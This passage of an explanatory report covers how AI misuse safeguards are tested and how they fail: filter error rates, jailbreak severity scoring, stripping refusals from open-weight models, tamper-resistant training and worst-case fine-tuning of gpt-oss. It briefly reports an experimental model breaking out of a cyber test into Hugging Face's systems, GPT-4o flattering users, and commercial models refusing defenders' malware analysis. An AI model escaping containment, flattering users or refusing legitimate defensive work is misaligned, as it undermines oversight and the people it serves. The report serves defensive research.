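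A filter also needs retesting when its instructions change. Fomin used four differently worded prompts to ask the same language model to look for prompt injections. Detection ranged from 11%, with 1.4% false positives, to 93%, with 18.9% false positives.

### What outside testers need

An outside tester with an ordinary account can count the harmful answers that get through but can't fill in the rest of the table of 1,000 requests. For that, the tester needs to know whether the filter flagged each request and how the model replies with the filter off. The company can provide both in one run by having the filter score every request without blocking any.

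A company can turn off its classifiers for a tester, or provide a version of the model trained without refusals, without giving access to the model's internals. Under Charnock and colleagues' scheme, both count as black-box access. But the tester needs activations to check a probe's inputs, or to find out whether a circuit breaker withstands attacks on the model's internal states. If the model's weights will be public, tests should also include further training meant to remove the safeguard.

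Outside testers usually get less than this. Charnock and colleagues report that these testers often have only black-box access, limited information that they can't verify, and days instead of weeks to run their tests. For example, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. If testers have to wait for the public release, limits on the number of requests can also prevent them from collecting enough data for a reliable result.

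The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't explain what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Minor updates and new models with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | Models with significantly greater capabilities |
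| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | Step-changes in capability, or releases that depend on the test results |

Companies are right to be cautious, because what a tester learns about a classifier's misses would also help an attacker. Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts and confidentiality agreements in addition to special APIs. These measures reduce the risk of a leak but take staff time. A company with little staff time to spare should probably start by giving testers the filter's verdicts and a version of the model without the filter. Testers can then answer the most basic question about the filter without seeing the model's design.

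### What a buyer can conclude from a published score

A published score applies to one version of a system, at one threshold, on one set of attacks. For example, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 blocked the technique that led to the model's temporary withdrawal "in over 99% of cases". A buyer can conclude that this technique will rarely work, but learns almost nothing about other techniques.

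A high detection rate can also come from a filter that flags nearly everything. One detector in Fomin's comparison caught 99.8% of malicious prompts but flagged 82.4% of harmless ones. Another, Meta's Llama Guard, flagged 3.0% of harmless prompts. It caught 97.4% of plainly harmful requests but only 28.9% of jailbreaks. A buyer who looked only at the 97.4% figure might greatly overestimate how well the filter stops jailbreaks.

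MLCommons, an industry consortium, has a benchmark that measures how much worse a system does under attack. It subtracts the share of acceptable replies under attack from the share without an attack. If a system gave acceptable replies to 95% of hazardous prompts without an attack and 75% under attack, the gap would be 20 percentage points. The attacks are publicly known, so a large gap is good evidence of weakness, while a small one shows only that the system withstands attacks its developer could have prepared for.

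A comparison between models may be a comparison between whole systems, including their providers' filters. Oathout and colleagues report that the leading open-weight model produced a violation on 44% of 1,849 cyber-misuse prompts, while every closed frontier model stayed under 16% and the best two stayed under 1%. If the closed models ran behind such filters, some of the difference comes from the filters. The comparison is still useful to a customer who would buy a closed model with its filters, but it doesn't show how often the model would produce violations without them.

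Before relying on a filter's score, a buyer should ask for the false positive rate, the result on withheld datasets and the result with the filter off. The buyer should then run the filter on their own harmless traffic. This test takes little time, and the seller's measurements often can't replace it.

### Rating the jailbreaks that testers find

Testers will eventually find a jailbreak, and the developer then has to decide how urgently to respond. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, developed with partner companies. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. 新智元's *Anthropic造了套AI越狱「刑法」！你的请求，四种死法* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the points for each of its four axes:

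| Axis | Points | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 to 4 | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Expert-level results with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | 0 to 2 | Works on a single vulnerability | Works across many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | 0 to 2 | Needs a lot of skilled work to produce an attack | Works with a single prompt |
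| Discoverability | 0 to 2 | Takes months of specialist work, or stays confidential | Already public |

Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that gets a model to reveal a dangerous flaw in one widely used program, and only a top expert could have found the flaw otherwise. The capability gain is 4. The prompt works on only that flaw, so breadth is 0. It works the first time, so ease of weaponization is 2. The researcher spent months finding the prompt and told only the developer, so discoverability is 0. The total is 6 out of 10.

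If someone then posts the prompt online, discoverability rises to 2 and the total to 8. If ordinary scanners can detect the flaw at the time of the assessment, the capability gain is 0. Scoring then stops, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 no matter how easy it is to use.

The total sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the developer has no quick fix or if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another. Adding points can produce odd rankings. A public, easy and broad jailbreak that helps attackers only slightly more than existing tools do would score 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7, more than the secret prompt that exposes a dangerous flaw. Assessors could raise the secret prompt's level, but only if they noticed the problem.

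The choice of baseline also matters a great deal. 新智元 reports that the jailbreak behind Fable 5's withdrawal would have rated CJS-0, because weaker models could produce the same results. It objects that Anthropic stands to benefit from the rules it is writing. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that an independent standards body should maintain the scale. It also points out that the same jailbreak is much more dangerous in an agent with access to a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot, a difference the four axes don't measure.

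In November, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a jailbreak rating system that covers capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, as Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. Until companies agree on a shared standard, a customer that receives a severity rating should ask which tools the assessor used as the baseline and whether the rating assumes a chatbot or an agent.

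## What releasing the weights does to each safeguard

A developer that serves its own model decides which safeguards apply to everyone who uses it. When it publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them becomes an operator and makes that decision for their own copy. The safeguards a new operator starts with depend on where the developer put them:

| Safeguard | Where it sits | What comes with the download | What the new operator can do |
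|---|---|---|---|
| Text filters | A separate program | Nothing, unless the developer also publishes the filter | Install a filter, or run the model without one |
| Probes | The serving software | Nothing, unless the developer also publishes the probe | Train and install a probe, or leave it out |
| Run-time steering | The serving software | Nothing | Steer the model in any direction, or not at all |
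| Account-level monitoring | The developer's records and staff | Nothing | Monitor its own users, or nobody |
| Refusal training | The weights | All of it | Keep it, strengthen it or train it away |
| Circuit breakers | The weights | All of it | Keep them, retrain them or train them away |
| Removing harmful material before training | A gap in what the weights contain | The gap | Leave the gap, or supply the knowledge from elsewhere |

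### What stays behind

The first four safeguards are not in the weights, so a new operator that wants them has to install its own. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* says that an organisation running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has to manage access controls, logging, monitoring and policy enforcement itself.

A developer can publish a filter along with its model. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) consider this very valuable but point out that anyone who has the model can trivially disable the filter.

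A developer could also publish a probe, since every operator would have the model the probe was trained on. But many operators fine-tune their copies, and Duan found that this often makes a probe less accurate. Publishing a probe also lets attackers practise against it on a private copy of the model before they try a service that uses the probe.

Account-level monitoring is harder to pass on, because it depends on seeing the traffic of many customers. A developer could publish its monitoring software, but each new operator would still see only its own users.

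### What travels with the weights

Every copy of a model starts with the refusals and circuit breakers its developer trained into it, but anyone with a copy can train it further. By 2023, researchers had shown that light fine-tuning could undo a model's refusals. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which circuit-breaker training protected a model as released but not after tampering.

Both methods act on a model that still has the harmful knowledge. Le and colleagues described an ability behind a circuit breaker as "gated, not destroyed", and the same applies to an ability behind refusals. If a developer instead removes the relevant material before training, the model has no hidden knowledge to unlock. Someone who wants that knowledge has to find it elsewhere and either train the model on it or include it in a prompt.

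That is a real obstacle, but a limited one. In another experiment Casper and colleagues describe, a model without knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when the prompt included a textbook or scientific paper with the answer. The person asking must already have the right document, so the model contributes less than one with that knowledge would. It may still help a reader who couldn't have understood the document alone. Researchers are trying to make both kinds of protection last longer under tampering, as the next section explains.

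### Willing and unwilling operators

A filter or probe can restrict users but not the operator, who can edit or delete it. When a developer offers a model only through its own API, everyone else is a user, so the developer's safeguards apply to a hospital and a criminal gang alike.

If the developer publishes the weights and both the hospital and the gang download them, the hospital can then use every internal method in the table. These methods can stop an employee who wants help diverting drugs, because the employee uses the hospital's system. They have no effect on the gang, which runs its own copy and can leave them out.

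Open weights give operators the widest choice of safeguards but don't require them to use any. A probe that can be an excellent safeguard on one server gives no protection on a server that doesn't run it. If a hospital measures the probe's error rate on its own system, the result applies only to that system.

Many operators fit neither description because they never think about safeguards. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) covers a European watchdog's study of image tools on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models. Seven of nine top tools would undress a woman in a picture when given a plain prompt, and only 3% of tools had any moderation. Image tools differ from language models, but the finding suggests that people who build on open models often don't add filters.

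Careless operators can also give criminals access to a model, even if they mean no harm themselves. *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* (Vicens, January 2026) reported that thousands of servers were running open language models outside the security controls of the major AI platforms. Researchers warned that hackers could easily take over these servers and use the models for spam, phishing or disinformation. They also found hundreds of cases in which someone had removed the model's guardrails.

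### Modified models in circulation

People who want a model without refusals usually don't have to modify one themselves. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, describes several such models on Hugging Face. Their creators advertise them as "unrestricted" or "abliterated", meaning that someone has removed the refusals.

Counts of these models differ, mostly because researchers searched for different things. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counted about 7,000 using two common labels. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of cybercrime, found 11,598 "uncensored" models among more than 700,000 on the platform, or less than 2%. Because the methods differed, the counts can't show whether the total is rising or falling.

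*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) explains much of the difference. Its researchers searched with 55 terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and looked through everything that 15 prolific producers had uploaded. A language model then sorted the 17,727 candidates:

| Type of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Original modified models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies | 8,164 |
| Merges of several models | 547 |
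| Datasets for removing safeguards | 178 |
| Total | 12,360 |

About two thirds of the repositories are compressed copies. Storing each weight in half a byte instead of two bytes shrinks a model with 70 billion weights from about 140 gigabytes to 35, so it fits on cheaper hardware. The copies also keep a modified model available if its creator or the platform deletes the original.

Some people may use a model without refusals only because it is the default in their application. The same researchers found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that integrate or recommend an uncensored model or use one by default.

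None of these figures measures harm. The models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* averaged 15,461 downloads, but a few popular ones account for a large share of the total, and one person can download a model many times. People also have harmless reasons to want fewer refusals, such as writing violent fiction or testing their own company's security.

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. The policy leaves room for interpretation, because a model without refusals could help with all of these without having been designed for any of them. In early October 2026, the platform removed a modified version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 that its creator had explicitly marketed for offensive cyber use. Other models with similar marketing stayed up, including some from the same creator. Hugging Face did not answer Transformer's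 questions about why it removed that model and left the others.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he objects to making the resulting models available to everyone. A hypothetical calculation illustrates why wider access matters. Suppose 1,000 people want harmful help, and a closed model's safeguards stop 95% of them, so 50 succeed. If an equally capable open-weight model appears and 100 of the 1,000 can strip out its safeguards, those 100 succeed along with 45 of the other 900, or 145 in total. If ready-made copies let 300 people get round the safeguards instead, the total rises to 335.

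The calculation assumes that the open-weight model is as capable as the closed one. In cybersecurity, the gap is now fairly small. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Safeguards hardly interfered with the tests. One of the models, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, but it answered after a few repeat attempts.

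Some open-weight models have weak safeguards even before anyone modifies them. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) describe tests of the unmodified GLM-5.3 at Anthropic. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, depending on the test, but never worked on the safeguarded Claude models. The comparison is between one model's own refusals and complete systems that may include filters, and Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer. But anyone who downloads GLM-5.3 gets only those refusals. According to Transformer, when the researchers removed them, the model complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests.

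In October 2026, CBS News covered the issue for a general audience in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Open-weight models are easier to manipulate because anyone can alter the weights, and they can lack oversight because the developer's monitoring is not released with the weights.

### Why a release can't be undone

A developer that finds a fault in a closed model can fix it for everyone at once. Casper and colleagues give the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI reversed after outside testers found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people download more than 3 million times a month. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that hundreds of versions with refusals removed have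 appeared since the model's release.

The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but each operator chooses whether to install it. A hospital probably will, while someone who benefits from the fault will keep the old version. Deleting the original files from a hosting platform only stops new downloads from that page, and people who already have copies can upload them again.

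AISI says that once the weights are released, the developer's options for monitoring users, improving safeguards and withdrawing the model are "lost permanently". Attackers can keep working on the same weights for years, so a safeguard that withstands every method known on the release date may fail against a later one, and the developer will have no way to respond. Better software for running agents may also make an old model more useful to attackers than it was when the developer tested it.

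The permanence of a weight release helps an operator that is willing to use safeguards, because no provider can change or retire the downloaded model and force the operator to retest its probe and filters.

### When someone steals closed weights

Theft has the same effect on safeguards as release, at least for the thief and anyone the thief shares the weights with. The developer's filters, probes and monitoring stay on its servers, so they don't cover the stolen copy, and anyone who has the copy can tamper with its refusals. The developer can block the thief's account and fix the security hole, but it can't get the copy back.

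A model's weights are small enough to steal. At one gigabit per second, copying the 140 gigabytes of a model with 70 billion weights takes about 19 minutes. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, would take about four and a half hours. The thief also needs hardware to run the model, which limits who could use a very large one, but compression reduces the amount of hardware needed.

A developer that never planned to release a model's weights may have put most of its safeguards outside them. Claude Fable 5's cyber classifiers, for example, are separate programs, so someone who stole only the weights would get the model's hacking ability without the classifiers. By contrast, a developer that plans an open release has a reason to test what happens when someone removes the safeguards, and can decide not to publish the weights.

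Theft also brings none of the benefits of a release, because hospitals, security teams and researchers can't legitimately use stolen weights. The developer may not know for some time that a copy exists. A company that relies on safeguards outside the weights therefore has to protect the weights as carefully as it tests the safeguards.

### Fine-tuning through an API

Customers can use a fine-tuning endpoint to weaken a model's refusals, and several of the experiments on removing safeguards that Casper and colleagues cite used such endpoints. But the provider keeps the weights and has several chances to intervene. It can:

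- screen the training examples and reject the job
- test the new model before the customer can use it
- run its usual filters and account monitoring on the model's traffic
- delete the model if the customer misuses it

Screening the examples can miss harmful data that a customer has deliberately disguised, and detecting such data is still an open problem. A provider that misses it can still catch the harmful requests and replies later, unless the customer has downloaded the weights.

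A text filter works on a customer's fine-tuned model without any changes, but the provider should check a probe's accuracy on each new version. A provider with thousands of customers would have to automate that check or rely mainly on text filters for fine-tuned models.

### Research that depends on open weights

Much of what outsiders know about internal safeguards comes from research on open-weight models, such as Zou and colleagues' work on circuit breakers and McKenzie and colleagues' work on probes. Anthropic and Google can study probes on their own closed models, but outsiders can't repeat that work without special access.

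AISI warns about misuse, but it also says that some safety research requires access to weights, including some of its own Model Transparency team's work. Casper and colleagues add that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers study a model close to the frontier. If every developer kept its weights private, the companies that sell the safeguards would produce nearly all the evidence about how well internal methods work.

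Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) argues that every model carries the assumptions and biases of the people who trained it, and that outsiders can inspect and revise these more easily when they have the weights. The company publishes open-weight models but opposes releasing weights indiscriminately. Weights alone leave a lot unexplained, because developers often keep the training data private. A researcher may find that a circuit breaker fails on some subject but be unable to tell whether the training data covered it.

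Open weights can also help people whom a closed model's safeguards wrongly block. Scientific American's *America’s AI giants want safety controls. China’s open models complicate that* (2026) reports that an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

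A provider could reduce such refusals by giving trusted defenders special access. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student in computer science at Cambridge, told Scientific American that some providers do this for researchers who study defence, but that academics who study offensive capabilities find it much harder to get.

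## Building in protection before a model's weights are released

Any protection that comes with a downloaded model has to be in its weights at release. Before then, the developer can keep dangerous material out of the training data, make the model's safeguards harder to remove, and test how dangerous the model becomes if someone removes them.

### Removing documents from the training data

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, in which it learns to predict text from sources such as web pages and scientific papers. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of removing documents related to biological threats from the pretraining data. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each, and compared models trained on filtered data with one trained on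 unfiltered data.

The filter is a cascade, like the ones operators use on live traffic. It first searches each document for blocklisted words. More than 90% of documents contain too few of these words to need a closer look, and stay in the training data. A small text classifier then scores the rest and removes those above a threshold. The classifier used 0.83% as much compute as training the model. The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs, which would cost less than $9,000 to rent at $3 per GPU-hour.

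The classifier keeps harmless documents that the blocklist would remove, such as a veterinary textbook that mentions pathogens on every page. In the last phase of training, the blocklist alone removed 9.4% of documents, while the blocklist and classifier together removed 5.0%. For the main part of pretraining, the researchers used only the blocklist because they preferred to remove too much rather than too little.

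The researchers measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of expert knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46% right, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a version in which the model doesn't see the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, circuit breakers suppressed the knowledge more than filtering did.

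The researchers tampered with the models by further training them on about 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, in 10,000 steps (updates of the weights). The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with earlier safeguards. Even fine-tuning on unrelated, harmless text quickly undid the circuit breakers, but it didn't affect the filtered models, which had no suppressed knowledge to recover.

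However, 10,000 steps is not much training. It took the researchers about 17 hours on two GPUs, or roughly $100 at the same rental price. They think good training data would be a bigger obstacle for an attacker than computing time, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. They also point out that a different attack might work better than theirs.

The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. But the researchers left virology and medical genetics out of the general-knowledge test because those subjects overlap with the material they had filtered out. A hospital laboratory therefore can't tell from these scores whether a filtered model could still help with its ordinary work on viruses.

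A filtered model can still use missing facts that a user supplies in the prompt. The researchers tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Adding circuit breakers made the filtered models much worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of safeguards worked when they both fine-tuned the model and gave it the abstract. The provider of a closed model could benefit from this limit by training the model without the knowledge and giving vetted virologists access to a separate database.

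The researchers also tried teaching models false information about biological threats, so that an attacker would have to correct it first. This worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores on the test. The researchers suspect that the false documents still made the models more familiar with the subject.

### What filtering can and can't remove

Filtering seems to work best on precise knowledge that appears in only a small share of documents. It seems to work less well on general tendencies, such as being abusive or going along with a harmful request, which a model can pick up without any specialist facts. Casper and colleagues report that removing material from a whole scientific field has produced lasting safeguards, while removing niche topics has not. It is still unclear whether filtering suits cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders need much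 of the same knowledge.

How thoroughly a developer filters probably matters too. OpenAI filtered hazardous content out of the pretraining data for its open-weight model, gpt-oss, and also cut several biology datasets by about half. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. The two models performed about equally well on biology, so the cut had no clear effect. If a fact appears in many documents, a model can easily learn it from half of them.

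### Removing single tokens

A document filter must keep or discard whole documents. If a 1,000-token article about farming has 60 tokens on a disease outbreak, discarding it loses 940 harmless tokens, but keeping it may teach the model something unwanted, because models can learn from fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from English web pages that contained occasional French sentences.

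Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, too few to have dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve related knowledge of biology. They compared two methods:

- With loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens, but training doesn't teach it to predict them.
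- With removal, the software also replaces the medical tokens with a placeholder, so the model never sees them.

Both methods need a label for every token. Rathi and Radford started with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into thousands of features that are easier for people to interpret. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens so that it covered "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". They trained a much smaller classifier on these labels and used it to filter the full training data.

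For the largest model, token removal made training on medicine 7,000 times less efficient, meaning that an unfiltered model could learn to predict medical text equally well in about 1/7,000 of the training time. Document filtering made training only about 30 times less efficient. The filtered models did little better than guessing on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly lowered their scores in biology but not in more distant subjects.

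The effect grew with model size. That is encouraging, but a trend measured in models with up to 1.8 billion weights may not continue in models hundreds of times larger.

Rathi and Radford also measured how much additional training it took to restore the models' medical ability. They compared token removal with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's activations for an unwanted subject. At the largest model size, an attacker needed 13 times as many training tokens to undo token removal as to undo RMU.

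After the same refusal training, models with medical tokens removed from their training data refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and didn't refuse noticeably more ordinary requests. This result goes against the worry that a model that knows nothing about a subject may not recognise requests it should refuse. The model trained with document filtering did badly on this test because it refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

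A probe on the larger filtered models could still distinguish medical tokens from others, only slightly less accurately than on an unfiltered model. An operator can therefore combine filtering with activation monitoring. But the filtered models were worse at distinguishing one medical specialty from another, so a developer that filters out several subjects may find it hard to train a different response to each.

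### Training against a simulated attacker

Filtering has to happen before pretraining. A developer that can't afford to retrain a finished model from scratch has to suppress knowledge the model already has and make that suppression hard to undo. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) developed a method for this, called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*.

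TAR starts with a model that has an ordinary safeguard and trains it in two nested loops. In the inner loop, a simulated attacker trains a copy of the model to get round the safeguard. In the outer loop, the software measures how far the attacker got and adjusts the original weights so that a similar attack would achieve less. It then simulates another attack on the adjusted weights. The outer loop minimises

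total loss = a × (tamper-resistance loss after the simulated attack) + b × (loss on ordinary text)

where a and b set the balance between the two goals. Without the second term, training could succeed by ruining the model, since a model that can't do anything can't do harm.

TAR's results depended heavily on the choice of tamper-resistance loss. For suppressing knowledge, TAR rewards high entropy, which means spreading probability evenly over the possible next tokens. Entropy has an upper limit, which with four possible tokens is reached when each has a probability of 25%. This loss held the simulated attacker back for the whole attack. Rewarding the model for making the attacker's prediction errors as large as possible worked less well because those errors have no upper limit. The model learned to make them enormous for the attacker's first few steps, after which the attacker recovered.

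In the 2025 conference version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues report these results for a model with 8 billion weights. The figures are percentages of correct answers, and random guessing would score 25%.

| Suppressed subject | Safeguard | Other subjects | Suppressed subject, before attacks | Suppressed subject, average after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | None | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
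| Biosecurity | RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| Biosecurity | TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemical security | None | 68.2 | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| Chemical security | RMU | 67.6 | 27.5 | 46.0 |
| Chemical security | TAR | 56.5 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity | None | 68.2 | 46.4 | 46.4 |
| Cybersecurity | RMU | 66.8 | 29.5 | 42.2 |
| Cybersecurity | TAR | 60.7 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

Before any attack, RMU worked about as well as TAR. TAR held up much better under attack, but it lowered scores in other subjects by 8 to 13 percentage points, a large loss for a model that people are meant to want to use. The last column averages up to 26 attacks, so the most effective one probably recovered more than that average.

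The published version of the TAR paper claims resistance to much shorter attacks than the 2024 version did. The 2024 abstract said that attackers could not remove the safeguards even after "thousands of steps" of fine-tuning, and the text described attacks of up to 5,000 steps. The published abstract says "hundreds of steps". The average recovery in biosecurity was about 7 percentage points in both versions.

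Casper and colleagues observed in a review first released in September 2025 that developers of tamper-resistant safeguards often report that their safeguards withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while other researchers' tests found that the best ones withstand only several hundred. In a talk that November, Casper gave a lower figure of a few dozen to perhaps a couple of hundred. The number of steps is a rough measure because an attacker can choose how much each step changes the weights.

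Simulating longer attacks should help, but TAR runs a new attack for every outer step. With 750 outer steps and attacks of 64 steps, that means 48,000 simulated steps for each kind of attack, unless the developer takes shortcuts. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a cheaper method called PATCHER. It runs one long attack, records the total change in the weights, and reuses that change for many defence steps:

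loss = α × (loss with the attacker's change added) + (1 − α) × (loss without it)

where α sets how much weight the attacked model gets. If each recorded attack served for 50 defence steps, the same 750 steps would need 15 attacks and 960 simulated steps.

In tests on a model with 1.5 billion weights, attackers fine-tuned it on one of three harmful datasets. The table shows how often the resulting model complied with one set of harmful requests:

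| Safeguard | First dataset | Second dataset | Third dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 56.0% | 70.4% | 76.1% |
| TAR | 91.2% | 92.1% | 97.0% |
| PATCHER | 18.2% | 37.1% | 71.4% |

PATCHER's abstract reports a 67.5% reduction compared with the second-best method on the first dataset, but the reduction on the third was only about 6%. TAR did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on all three datasets, which is another reason to trust a defence more when someone other than its inventors has tested it.

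### TamperBench

Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) built *TamperBench*, a common test for such defences. They applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights, including five versions of Llama 3 8B with added defences. Seven kinds were deliberate attacks, and two were ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data, which can weaken refusals by accident.

The researchers scored each tampered model for harm and usefulness. StrongREJECT, an automated grader, gave each reply to a harmful request a score from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the reply was. They measured usefulness with 140 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question. They tried 40 settings for each attack on each model and kept the most harmful result that lowered the MMLU-Pro score by no more than 10%.

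The usefulness limit excludes models that comply with everything but have lost too much ability to be useful. Without the limit, accuracy fell from 59% to 18% in one case. The limit isn't very precise, because a score of 45% on 140 questions has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

The attacks worked on every model. Models with 7 to 8 billion weights and no added defence had worst scores between 0.86 and 0.90. In a smaller test, a model with 70 billion weights reached 0.93, so its larger size alone did not protect it.

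TAR reduced the worst score the most, by 0.12 compared with the undefended Llama model. But even before any tampering, the model with TAR scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, while the undefended model scored about 45%. Some of the loss came from answers that didn't follow the required format, but most came from wrong answers.

CRL, a method that builds on circuit breakers, preserved the model's abilities. It lowered the average harm score after ordinary fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but barely lowered the worst score under deliberate attacks, from 0.88 to 0.87. It could still help a hospital that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its discharge letters and doesn't want to weaken the model's refusals by accident.

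The researchers then themselves applied seven defences to three models. None resisted the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. They also tuned two of the defences against a much weaker attack of at most 64 steps. One of these, Booster, cut the harm score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama 3 8B. Against a full-strength attack, the harm score was at least 0.82 for every version of both defences.

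These results cover safeguards that make a model refuse, so they don't apply to filtered training data. Hossain and colleagues did not test PATCHER either. Current evidence favours filtering when it is still possible. Tamper-resistant training may stop accidental damage and casual attempts, but a developer shouldn't count on it to stop a determined attacker.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

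A developer that can't rely on its safeguards staying in place needs to know what the model can do without them. The UK AI Security Institute points out that testing only inputs and outputs can't measure the risk from changes to the model. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI therefore made modified versions like those an attacker might make, and kept them private.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions for the release decision: whether an attacker could bring the model up to OpenAI's "High" level of capability, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. In biology, "High" means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Wallace and colleagues assumed a skilled attacker who had a computing budget of at least a million dollars but could not build a comparable model from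 scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods to remove the larger gpt-oss model's refusals and train it to do as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity, with access to tools such as a web browser.

For the first question, the researchers compared the modified gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below "High". The modified gpt-oss did worse than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, where it was one point ahead. On tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, the two were about equal on average. Much of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored about 0% because it always refused, while the modified version did better than the human experts. The modified version still did worse than the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

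In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference, partly because the original model had not refused the test tasks. The modified model scored below o3, and neither could complete a simulated attack on a network without hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the modified gpt-oss did not reach "High" in either field.

To see how much gpt-oss added, the researchers compared it with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The modified version was generally the strongest in biology and scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's model on the SecureBio tests. But on most of OpenAI's own tests, another open model did about as well as the unmodified gpt-oss. OpenAI had not given the other models the same extra training, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added.

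These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. Transformer reports that OpenAI had delayed the release in July for more safety testing. A score below o3's doesn't mean gpt-oss is less risky, because OpenAI can monitor how people use o3 but not what they do with a downloaded gpt-oss. The developer still has to judge how much ability is acceptable in a model whose use it can't monitor.

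### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

Thinking Machines described a similar process in July 2026 for two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. It combined its own tests with a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the models' worst-case capabilities, and gave four outside organisations early access:

| Organisation | What it tested |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | General misuse |
| Handshake AI | Conversations with vulnerable users, including about self-harm and child safety |
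| FAR.AI | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks |
| Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage and whether the models notice they are being tested |

Thinking Machines' internal tests covered text, images and audio in 17 languages, and paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that looked similar. Both models' results were in line with those of other open-weight models. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open models posed.

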